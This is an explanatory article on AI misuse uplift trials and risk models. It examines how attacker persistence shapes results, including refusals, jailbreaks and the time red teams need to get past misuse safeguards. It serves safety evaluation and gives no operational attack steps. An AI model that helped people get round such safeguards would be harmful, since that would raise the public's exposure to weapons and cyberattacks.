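# Attacker motivation and persistence in studies of AI misuse uplift

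## What uplift studies measure and which attacker they assume

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it towards a harmful task, such as a step in making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. This gain is called *uplift*. Developers and government institutes run these studies because a model's score on a written test is a poor guide to what someone could do with the model in a laboratory. Developers use the results to help decide how strong a model's safeguards should be.

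Uplift studies use volunteers in place of real attackers, so every study makes assumptions about what those attackers are like. The assumed attacker is usually committed and keeps going through failure, cost and delay. Not every real attacker fits this description. Some act on impulse, some want an audience, and some drop the plan once it gets tedious.

A *misuse safeguard* is any measure a developer takes to try to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests, banning accounts or checking identities. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A *novice* has little or no training in the field of the harmful task. A *threat model* describes who might attack, why, by what route and with what resources.

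### The standard trial

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, the design used in medicine to test drugs. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly split them into two groups and set both groups the same task. One group can use an AI system, normally alongside the internet, while the control group has only the internet. The difference between the two groups' scores is the estimate of uplift. Researchers can attribute this difference to the AI because chance decided who got it.

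*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. An appendix collects advice from people who have run uplift trials, and much of it concerns preventing unintended AI use from distorting the comparison. Search engines now include AI answers in their results, so some researchers limit the control group to online resources from 2023. Participants may also use a chatbot at home. For safety, researchers normally test a related but harmless task instead of the dangerous one, and it may be an imperfect proxy.

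*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial of this design at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The participants were ten employees with no hands-on laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. All ten attempted a routine, harmless procedure with bacteria that took about three days, with each day's work depending on the day before. Each participant could make two attempts, and an expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck.

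The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

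### Skill, motivation and persistence

An attacker's skill, motivation and persistence all matter here, and a person can easily have one without the others. Skill is what the person can already do. Motivation is why they start, such as a grievance, money, a cause, curiosity or a wish to be noticed. Persistence is how much time and effort they will spend before giving up. An untrained person may work for a year on something that a trained chemist might drop after an afternoon. A strong motive doesn't guarantee persistence either, since even overwhelming rage can fade within days.

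Researchers running a trial vary only AI access. They control for skill by choosing who takes part. Romero-Severson and colleagues took only people without laboratory experience, and McCaslin and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have tested novices to explain how they defined "novice". Researchers set motivation and persistence for all participants at once, through recruitment, pay and the timetable. Nobody can recruit terrorists for a study, so researchers have to guess which of a terrorist's characteristics matter most and find volunteers who share them.

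McCaslin and colleagues write that threat models "often involve highly motivated, persistent individuals" and that payment should aim to give study participants similar motivation. They suggest an hourly rate that suits the participants' skill, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest that pay could emulate a malicious actor's motivation, but they caution that it may attract people who care mainly about the money and approach the task accordingly. They add that the sum must not be so large that it becomes coercive, so research ethics limits how closely pay can reproduce an attacker's motivation.

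Paying participants only partly substitutes for an attacker's motive. A bonus gives a volunteer a reason to continue until the study ends, but it doesn't reproduce the fear of arrest, the second thoughts and the competing demands of ordinary life that might make a real attacker stop. Other features of the design also keep people going. At Los Alamos, an expert was available to help anyone who got stuck, whereas a person alone in a garage may give up. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to remove anything in the study environment that causes participants *friction*, meaning extra effort, when they use the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists attrition, the loss of participants along the way, among the threats to a trial's validity. Dropouts leave a statistician with missing data, but they are also the result a developer wants when putting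 an obstacle in an attacker's path.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for study size based on how readily the imagined attacker gives up. The group with AI should be about as large as one divided by the chance that the attacker stops using the AI after a recent failure. For a highly dedicated attacker they put that chance at 1%, which gives a group of 100. The reasoning is that such an attacker will make about a hundred tries and could achieve a success that comes once in a hundred tries, so the study has to be large enough to detect one. A group of 100 would still miss such an event about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and they offer the figure only as a starting point. The rule suits only studies that assume a committed attacker, because a 50% chance of quitting would give a group of two, which is too small to be useful.

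### The actor in company safety frameworks

The developers describe the same attacker, mostly by skill and resources, in their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities would call for which protections.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns models that could significantly help individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons and a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it when such a team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

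Neither description includes a motive or a point at which the attacker would give up. Anthropic brings up persistence only when it discusses safeguards. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". But it declines to guarantee that it will always meet this standard itself, because it faces "continually adaptive attackers", people who try something else after a failure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes more determined opponents. The company says there that it set a goal, which it completed in October, for testing its own defences, partly in the hope of staying ahead of state-sponsored actors with large teams devoted to bypassing its safeguards.

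OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more than a complete beginner has. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI also distinguishes attackers by skill, and worries about both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors.

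For cyberattacks, a threshold can be defined entirely by the model's abilities, without reference to the person using it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The wording of these thresholds may change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

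In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind describes looking for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give threat actors enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it calls the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This standard again classifies attackers by their resources.

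### Why assume a committed attacker

The main reason to assume a determined attacker is that these studies aim at an upper bound. A developer about to release a model wants to know whether anyone could use it to cause a catastrophe, and people who try harder and longer should do at least as well as people who try less. A sensible test therefore uses determined participants who are trained to use the AI well and given either a model without safeguards or help with jailbreaking. McCaslin and colleagues discuss all of these measures for studies of maximal performance. If determined participants fail under these conditions, a half-hearted attacker facing the full set of safeguards should fail too. With bored participants, the same negative result would be uninformative, because nobody could tell whether the model was unhelpful or the participants had lost interest.

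The most serious harms also require sustained work. At Los Alamos, a single routine procedure took about three days, even with the materials supplied and an expert in the room. Anthropic lists design, testing, formulation and dissemination as steps for a new biological or chemical weapon. Someone who quits after an early setback will not get through all of these, even with a chatbot's help, and the few who could finish are persistent almost by definition. This argument seems right for mass-casualty weapons, but it is weaker for harms that a person could complete in a single sitting, because impulsive people can finish those too.

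The upper bound is looser than it sounds because trials last only days or weeks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that what novices learn from an AI over days may differ greatly from what they learn over months, so the bound does not cover an attacker who has a year to work.

The other reason is that the bound applies to what people achieve, while uplift is a difference between two groups, and persistence helps the control group as well. A patient person with a search engine may eventually finish the task, so the AI appears to have added little, although it might have enabled someone who would have quit after the first setback to finish too. At Los Alamos, the group with AI was two completions ahead after the first attempt and only one ahead after the second. Ten people are far too few to establish anything, but we would expect the gap to narrow if a second try partly substitutes for the AI's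 help. Romero-Severson and colleagues make the related point that a task cannot reveal uplift if most of the control group can finish it. A trial full of persistent participants may therefore overstate what an ordinary attacker could achieve and understate how much the AI would help them.

### Who starts, who quits, and why

Everyone in an uplift trial has already decided to attempt the task, so the trial doesn't measure how many people outside it would make that decision or whether AI changes the number. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this point about hacking in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that risk assessment has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate the damage, and that capability tests cover only the first of these and part of the second. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on whether it saves them money, lets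 them reach more victims, needs little expertise and helps them avoid detection.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. Writing the email may never have been the hard part, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda leave both explanations open. The figures are several model generations old, so they are weak evidence about phishing today. But they show that a capability can exist for a year without a visible rise in attacks, which no trial of volunteers could have predicted.

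Trials are equally uninformative about when attackers would give up. When a paid volunteer stops depends on the pay and the timetable, so it isn't evidence of an attacker's patience. A study that removes the safeguards also can't show which safeguard would have made someone stop, because its participants never meet a refusal, a banned account or a day's wait. Leaving the safeguards on would help only if the researchers also recorded when each person gave up and what had happened just before. Otherwise, a participant who quit after one refusal could get the same final score as one who got past every refusal and then failed at the lab work.

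This affects what developers choose to build. Suppose a safeguard only adds an hour of tedious work to a harmful task. It would show almost no benefit in a trial built around committed attackers, because it would barely hinder them, but it might stop somebody acting on one evening's anger. Its value depends on how many of the people who start are of each kind, which the standard trial does not measure.

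## How hard participants tried in the published trials

Several teams running the published uplift trials recorded attendance, step-by-step progress and refusals, which give some indication of how hard participants tried, although no trial was designed to find out who gives up. The earliest studies help least because they tested planning and information-gathering, which take less patience than carrying out a plan. One example is RAND's 2024 red-team study of biological attacks, in which participants played the attackers. Later trials had novices work in laboratories, try to break into practice computer systems, or answer hard biology questions for hours at a time.

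For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which aimed at least partly to assess the worst an attacker could do with the AI. The teams recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches, so the participants were people they could easily reach who were willing and available. Someone who signs up for weeks of supervised work has probably already shown more patience than someone who asks a chatbot a single question in anger. Paskov and colleagues add that published results often omit important details of method because of safety concerns.

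### Pay, timetables and attendance

The longest of these trials took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for the research organisation Active Site and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five harmless laboratory tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

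Participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions, or 156 hours in total. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. They could leave at any time and keep what they had earned, but they would lose the remaining wages and the bonus. They also had to be available for the whole period to qualify, which excluded anyone who already doubted that they would last eight weeks.

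Under these conditions, participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Twenty-five people (16%) stopped early or attended fewer than 35 sessions, the minimum for completing the study. Of these, 13 were in the AI group and 12 were in the control group. Access to AI made no visible difference to how many people stayed. However, with so few dropouts only a large difference would have shown up, and both groups had the same financial reason to stay.

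Not all of the 25 participants who fell below the attendance threshold had given up. Two left within 48 hours without opening the AI tools, which looks like giving up, but someone who came to 34 sessions and spent as much as 136 hours in the laboratory also fell below the threshold. Good attendance is not a reliable sign of effort either, because participants only had to be present for 90% of a session for it to count. Some members of the AI group hardly used the models, while the heaviest user's total was 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text).

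Hong and colleagues also removed one obstacle that might have made people quit. Participants had to complete the first task, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, before starting the others, and many failed it at first. On the second day the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on, and anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 could start the next tasks anyway. This was sensible, because a trial in which most people are stuck on the first task provides little evidence about the rest. But a real attacker who is stuck at the first step has no researchers to let him move on.

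Participants quit even less often in the small pilot at Los Alamos. Six of the ten failed on their first attempt. All six tried again, and three of them completed the procedure. Participants had an expert in the room to help, and would have lost only a few more days if they had failed a second time.

Participants had more freedom to stop in a study of computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 57 novices, 47 with technical backgrounds and ten from outside science and engineering. They answered written questions for $28 an hour and did programming exercises for $50 an hour, with time limits of between 90 minutes and 13 hours. Every half hour, they recorded their best answer so far. A task ended when time ran out or when a participant decided that they had made no real progress since the last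 check.

This rule let people give up on a problem, which is closer to how someone behaves alone at home. Even so, participants who gave up were only abandoning a question someone else had set, and those with many questions to answer could move on to another. Most people answering the written questions were also staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues count this as a safeguard because it gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep working on a question they found hopeless.

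### Progress through the early steps

Active Site's main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, so the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it weak evidence that the AI gave no help. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

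The final success rate also doesn't show how far people got before they failed. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting work, requesting materials and requesting the right materials, and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. More of its members started the tasks, and they tended to get further. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

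These results are suggestive, but 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at several steps at once. The progress curves also fall in the same way whether a participant tries a step and fails or abandons the task to work on another one. Participants could choose which of the open tasks to work on, so low numbers at a late step may partly reflect their choices and the time they had left.

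RAND found a similar pattern in computer hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had AI tools. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and they worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges on practice systems. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, so even the 18 points could be partly luck.

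Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people about equally at every stage. They think AI gave participants some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They also advise companies' security teams to prepare for "increased attacker persistence" among people who misuse AI.

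The motivation part of this explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the skills part. A novice who doesn't understand the first question may need only a clear explanation from a chatbot. Or the novice may have been about to give up, and an early success persuaded them to continue. Either would produce a large gain at the start of the chain. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record how long each person kept trying after getting stuck, and check whether people with AI kept trying for longer.

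In a paid study, a person who can't get past the first step usually keeps trying and may eventually succeed, so part of the AI's help shows up as saved time. In Active Site's study, for instance, people who mastered the liquid-measuring exercise typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. An unpaid person without AI might have given up before the sixth attempt. If AI helps mostly at the beginning, its largest effect could be on people who would otherwise have quit at that point, and a trial that keeps them participating will measure only part of that effect.

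Aguirre and colleagues also compared speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures cover only people who finished, so the groups being compared may differ. If AI helps some weaker or less patient novices finish, their times count towards the AI group's average, while similar novices in the control group don't finish and are left out. The speedup for a given novice could then be larger than 2.2 times.

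### Confidence, effort and frustration

Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models had often given wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA-assembly task, and a beginner had little chance of noticing these errors before the experiment failed.

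Participants' ratings of their own workload, which they gave each day in a standard questionnaire, changed much less. The average score for effort fell from 5.7 in the first week to 5.1 in the last among people with AI, and from 5.7 to 5.4 among those without. Individual scores varied by about two points around these averages, so the declines are small. Frustration fell a little in both groups. Hong and colleagues conclude that participants were disappointed with the AI specifically, not just tired of difficult work.

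These participants lost some faith in the tool but mostly kept attending. This is unsurprising, since they had a wage, a timetable and other sources to turn to, and it is weak evidence of how an attacker would respond to the same disappointment. Someone who attempts a task only because a chatbot makes it look easy could well stop when the chatbot is wrong, while someone with a firm goal would be more likely to look for a video, as the participants did.

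Zhang and colleagues had an AI system label participants' written comments. They estimated that access to AI raised the share of comments expressing confidence by 33 percentage points and the share expressing frustration by 39 points, though the second estimate is very imprecise, with a range from 10 to 65 points. Confidence might keep a person going and frustration might make them stop, but the study does not show which mattered more, since all the participants were doing paid work.

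### What extra time was worth

A control group that keeps trying can catch up with the AI group, as it partly did on the second attempt at Los Alamos. The results for cell growing at Active Site, the only central task that most participants managed, show how much the length of a trial can matter. The researchers estimated that half of the AI group had succeeded after about 31 days and half of the control group after about 45. If the trial had ended on day 40, most of the AI group would have succeeded, but less than half of the control group. By the end of the eight weeks, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group had succeeded.

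Nobody knows how the results would have changed if the trial had run longer than eight weeks. More of the control group might have learned to grow cells, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. On the harder tasks, the AI group's small lead in the early steps might have led to more completions, which would have widened the gap. Hong and colleagues raise the second possibility and suggest that future studies may need to run longer.

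The estimates of time to success also depend on how the researchers treated people who quit. They counted each of these people up to the day they left and then removed them from the calculation, a standard method called censoring, because they wanted to estimate how quickly people would succeed if nobody dropped out. This is a reasonable way to measure how the AI affects skill, but applying the estimates to real attackers assumes that all of them are committed.

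In the computer-based study, extra time had the opposite effect from the one at Los Alamos. People with AI improved their answers from one half-hour check to the next on most question sets, while people without it hardly improved. Over the whole study, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a little more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

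The difference between the two studies probably comes from what a beginner can learn by persisting. At Los Alamos, the second attempt repeated a procedure that participants had already practised, with an expert on hand. A novice with a search engine and an advanced virology question may read for an hour and still not understand the terms. The 13-hour exercise, an exception in the computer-based study, fits this explanation. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, and with that source the control group could make progress without AI and did about as well as the AI group (58% against 53%).

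In that study, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. The extra time can't fully explain the result, because novices without AI also had up to 90 minutes and scored 5%. Still, the comparison describes novices who were willing to spend much longer on a question than the experts were allowed.

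### Refusals

Active Site's trial provides almost no information about safeguards. The researchers had the safety classifiers switched off. These programs screen conversations with a model and block dangerous ones. The tasks were also harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse.

Aguirre and colleagues report that a model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI access in RAND's hacking trial. Of those refused, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which is about a fifth of the AI group, or roughly 16 people. The refusals made participants less efficient, and RAND lists them among the factors that affected uplift.

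Sending a third or fourth message is a minor nuisance for participants, because they have permission to do the exercise, have set the time aside, and won't be reported. The number of follow-ups therefore measures how much effort the refusals demanded from people who had good reason to continue, not how many people without such a reason would have quit after the first refusal.

Zhang and colleagues judge safeguards much more harshly. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them, and conclude that current techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because it comes from written comments rather than from asking participants whether safeguards had got in their way. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, guided by general questions, including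 one about when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating. An AI system then searched these comments for complaints about safety filters. The 89.6% would therefore include anyone who met a refusal, rephrased the request and didn't mention it.

The labelling was also unreliable. It recorded refusals for 25% of the cases with AI and 22% of those without, although people working without AI had no model that could refuse them. The percentages match a total of 77 cases with AI, but the study had only 57 participants, so the analysis apparently counted some people more than once. Still, serious trouble with safeguards would probably have come up in the comments more often, so the finding supports the modest conclusion that refusals rarely stood out as a major obstacle for people who were paid to finish a task. RAND's count is a better guide to how often people encountered refusals, at least in hacking.

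### Two biases in opposite directions

Participants in the trials were paid and worked to a timetable, which prevented most of the quitting that would happen outside a study. The trials therefore overstate the chance of success for attackers who give up easily.

The same trials also limited how much effort participants could make. Active Site's participants could not study the subject outside the sessions or email anyone for advice, and their work ended on a fixed date in August. RAND's participants had eight hours. A committed attacker could read every evening, pay for a course, ask a knowledgeable friend or continue for another year, so the trials understate such an attacker's chance of success.

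The ban on homework helped keep the control group away from chatbots, although four of the 76 admitted to using AI at some point during the study. The limits make the difference between the groups easier to trust, but they also make the participants less realistic as attackers.

Most participants at Active Site put in close to 150 hours. Few stopped after an evening, and none could carry on for a thousand hours, though real attackers might do either. A success rate of 5% is therefore too high for people who act on impulse and too low for people who would devote a year to it. These two biases don't cancel out, because they concern different people. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and the cap on effort is one more reason for that caution.

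It is harder to say whether the biases raise or lower the estimate of uplift. Keeping people in the study who would otherwise quit may hide some of the AI's help with the first obstacles. But if the AI's mistakes discourage people, keeping them in also makes the AI look more useful than it would be to someone free to quit. A longer trial could favour either the AI group or the control group. No single correction for effort would suit all of these results.

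### Newer models

Developers have since surpassed the models tested in all four trials. The Los Alamos trial used OpenAI's o1, and the other three used models available in 2025. Participants in Active Site's eight-week trial gained access to two newer models partway through. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they had more practice with it.

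RAND has measured how quickly its own hacking results became outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had managed in eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The person running it needed no real knowledge of hacking and did little except deal with stalled processes.

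The 18-point gain therefore reflects what novices did with the chatbots of 2025, when they had to carry out each step themselves. A novice needs much less patience to finish the same challenge when an agent does most of the work. The laboratory results are also dated, though probably in a different way. Newer tools make fewer of the DNA sequence errors that held back Active Site's participants, but someone still has to do the bench work over many days and can still tire of it.

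## A model of attackers who may give up

A mathematical model can include attackers giving up as one of its inputs, even though trials with paid volunteers can't show how many would. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and must show that its safeguards keep the added risk acceptable.

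A developer can pay testers to attack its safeguards and learn that getting past them takes, say, 20 hours. The developer can't work out from that figure alone how much harm the safeguards prevent, because that depends on how many attackers would spend 20 hours. The model estimates how far such barriers "actually dissuade real-world misuse", according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where three of the model's six co-authors worked. Other risk models often leave this step out. The model of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, starts from attackers who already have the AI capabilities they need.

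### How the uplift model works

The central formula gives the expected harm per year, R:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and t is the time a person spends on an attempt. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends that long. The last term, f(t), is the persistence distribution, which describes how many people stop after a day, a month or a year. Clymer and colleagues call it the "willingness to pay" distribution, measured in time rather than money.

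The integral is the average chance of success, with the chance at each length of time weighted by the share of attackers who spend that long. Suppose 80% of attackers stop after a month and have a 1% chance of success, while the other 20% continue for a year and have a 10% chance. The average chance is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, of which 2 percentage points come from the attackers who continue for a year.

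The developer calculates R for a world with no AI assistant, one with an unprotected assistant and one with the safeguarded assistant. The number of attempts, the damage and the persistence distribution stay the same in all three, and only the success curve p(t) changes. The assistant's uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

As published, Equation 2 should give the risk without any assistant but mistakenly uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. Taken literally, this would make the starting risk as high as the risk from an AI with no safeguards, so the uplift of any safeguarded assistant would be zero or negative. Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for the world without AI, and their description of the steps makes clear that they meant to use it.

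In the model, safeguards add time to an attack. Suppose an attacker makes 180 requests over 60 days, at three a day, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 30 days. On day 90, this attacker has the same chance of success that an assistant without safeguards would have given on day 60. The safeguards stretch the time axis of p(t), so an attacker who gives up on day 80 no longer reaches that chance of success. In the paper's notation, making r requests at a rate of Q per day takes r/Q days of ordinary work plus E(r) days of evasion.

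To estimate E(r), the developer pays a red team to extract answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. The system simulates account bans by telling testers when they would have been banned and adding the time that a separate team needed to get past the identity checks. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better at this than a typical novice, so that any error makes the measured times too short rather than too long. They also worry that testers will get bored and stop looking for weaknesses, and suggest paying bonuses and dropping the worst performers.

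This arrangement separates the effort needed to get past the safeguards from attackers' willingness to make that effort. The red team estimates the effort needed, but the developer relies on threat experts to judge attackers' willingness, since nobody has measured how persistence varies among people who attempt this kind of attack.

### What the model assumes about persistence

Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and they assume that nobody succeeds faster. This seems reasonable for an attack that takes months of work. But it excludes nearly all low-persistence actors, so the calculation leaves out the benefit of a safeguard that turns away a thousand people on their first evening. If a better AI system cut the work to ten days, the model would also exclude everyone who finished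 in that time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and say that all of them can be made conservative. Here, that would mean counting much shorter efforts as attempts.

They also fix the number of attempts per year, so AI can't lead more people to try. Other models let that number vary. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), AI can raise the share of people who try to make a virus, and in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), it can raise the volume of cyberattacks.

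In the uplift model, AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. It can't change the damage a successful attack does or how patient an attacker is. The model also treats all hours alike, so an hour of refusals uses up as much patience as an hour of visible progress. That is probably wrong for many people. Someone might happily spend a weekend on work that is going well but stop after twenty minutes of obstruction, and the model would then understate the effect of friction. It could also overstate that effect for a person who enjoys beating a filter.

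The uplift model also makes the simplifying assumption that people start regardless of the difficulty and run out of patience along the way. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender invests first and the attacker then chooses how much effort is worthwhile. When effort costs enough, this attacker doesn't attack at all, even without extra protection. A criminal working for profit may well reason like this. The uplift model seems to better describe someone who starts in anger without estimating how long the task will take.

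### A jailbreak and a three-month lag

The persistence distribution also affects how quickly a developer must respond when its safeguards fail. The worst failure is a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. Once such a jailbreak circulates, the safeguards no longer slow down anyone who has it.

Clymer and colleagues simulated attempts that began at random dates, with a universal jailbreak appearing on a chosen day. Each attacker then kept the progress already made and continued at the speed an unprotected assistant would allow. Averaged over many runs, the annual risk rose and crossed the hypothetical developer's limit three months after the jailbreak. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time.

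The lag exists because the simulated attacks take a long time even with an unprotected assistant. An attacker who gets the jailbreak today still has most of the work to do, and some attackers will give up before finishing. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such fast attacks as an open problem. The three-month figure depends on the example settings, including the developer's limit, so it isn't an estimate of how long a real company would have. It also rests on the assumption that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try.

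The pseudo-code printed with the simulation seems to contain an error that exaggerates the risk. After the jailbreak, it adds the attacker's earlier progress to a total that already includes it. If the team ran the code in this form, the simulated risk rose too quickly, and the lag for those settings should be longer than three months.

### A worked example with two kinds of attacker

In a simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, 100 people start the same harmful task. Ninety-five are casual, or low-persistence, and give up after 5 hours on average. The other five are committed and last 500 hours on average. Attackers succeed if they put in the hours the task requires and fail if they stop sooner.

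Within each group, persistence follows an exponential distribution, so a person's chance of quitting in the next hour is the same however long they have already worked. The share of a group that lasts at least L hours is exp(−L/m), where m is the group's mean persistence in hours. The mean is 5 hours for the casual group and 500 hours for the committed group, so about 14% of the casual group and about 98% of the committed group last through a 10-hour task.

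Without AI, the task takes 200 hours. About 3.4 people finish it, all of them committed, because the chance that a casual attacker lasts 200 hours is practically zero. If AI cuts the task to 10 hours, about 17.8 people finish, of whom 12.9 are casual. The number of committed finishers rises only from 3.4 to 4.9, since most of them would have finished without AI.

Next, the developer adds a safeguard that costs everyone five hours.

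| Task | Casual finishers | Committed finishers | Total | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 100% |
| 200 hours plus 5 of friction | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 100% |
| 10 hours | 12.9 | 4.9 | 17.8 | 28% |
| 10 hours plus 5 of friction | 4.7 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 51% |

Five hours of friction cuts completions by 46% on the short task and by 1% on the long task. It also raises the committed attackers' share of those who finish the short task from 28% to 51%, although the number of committed attackers who finish it barely changes.

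A short derivation explains the difference. With F hours of friction, the share of a group that finishes falls from exp(−L/m) to exp(−(L + F)/m). Dividing the new share by the old one gives exp(−F/m), the fraction of would-be finishers who still finish. Friction therefore stops this fraction of them:

1 − exp(−F/m)

The length of the task, L, cancels out, so within a single group only the added effort and the mean persistence matter. Five hours of friction stops 1 − exp(−5/5), or 63%, of the casual attackers who would have finished, and 1 − exp(−5/500), or 1%, of the committed ones. The length of the task still matters across the whole population, because it determines how many of the would-be finishers are casual. On the 10-hour task, 72% of them are, so the overall cut is 72% of 63% plus 28% of 1%, or 46%. On the 200-hour task, none of them are, so the overall cut is 1%.

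Adding friction soon brings diminishing returns. Raising it from five hours to 20 would reduce the number of people who finish the short task from 17.8 to 4.9, nearly all of them committed attackers. Another 20 hours would stop only 0.4 more people.

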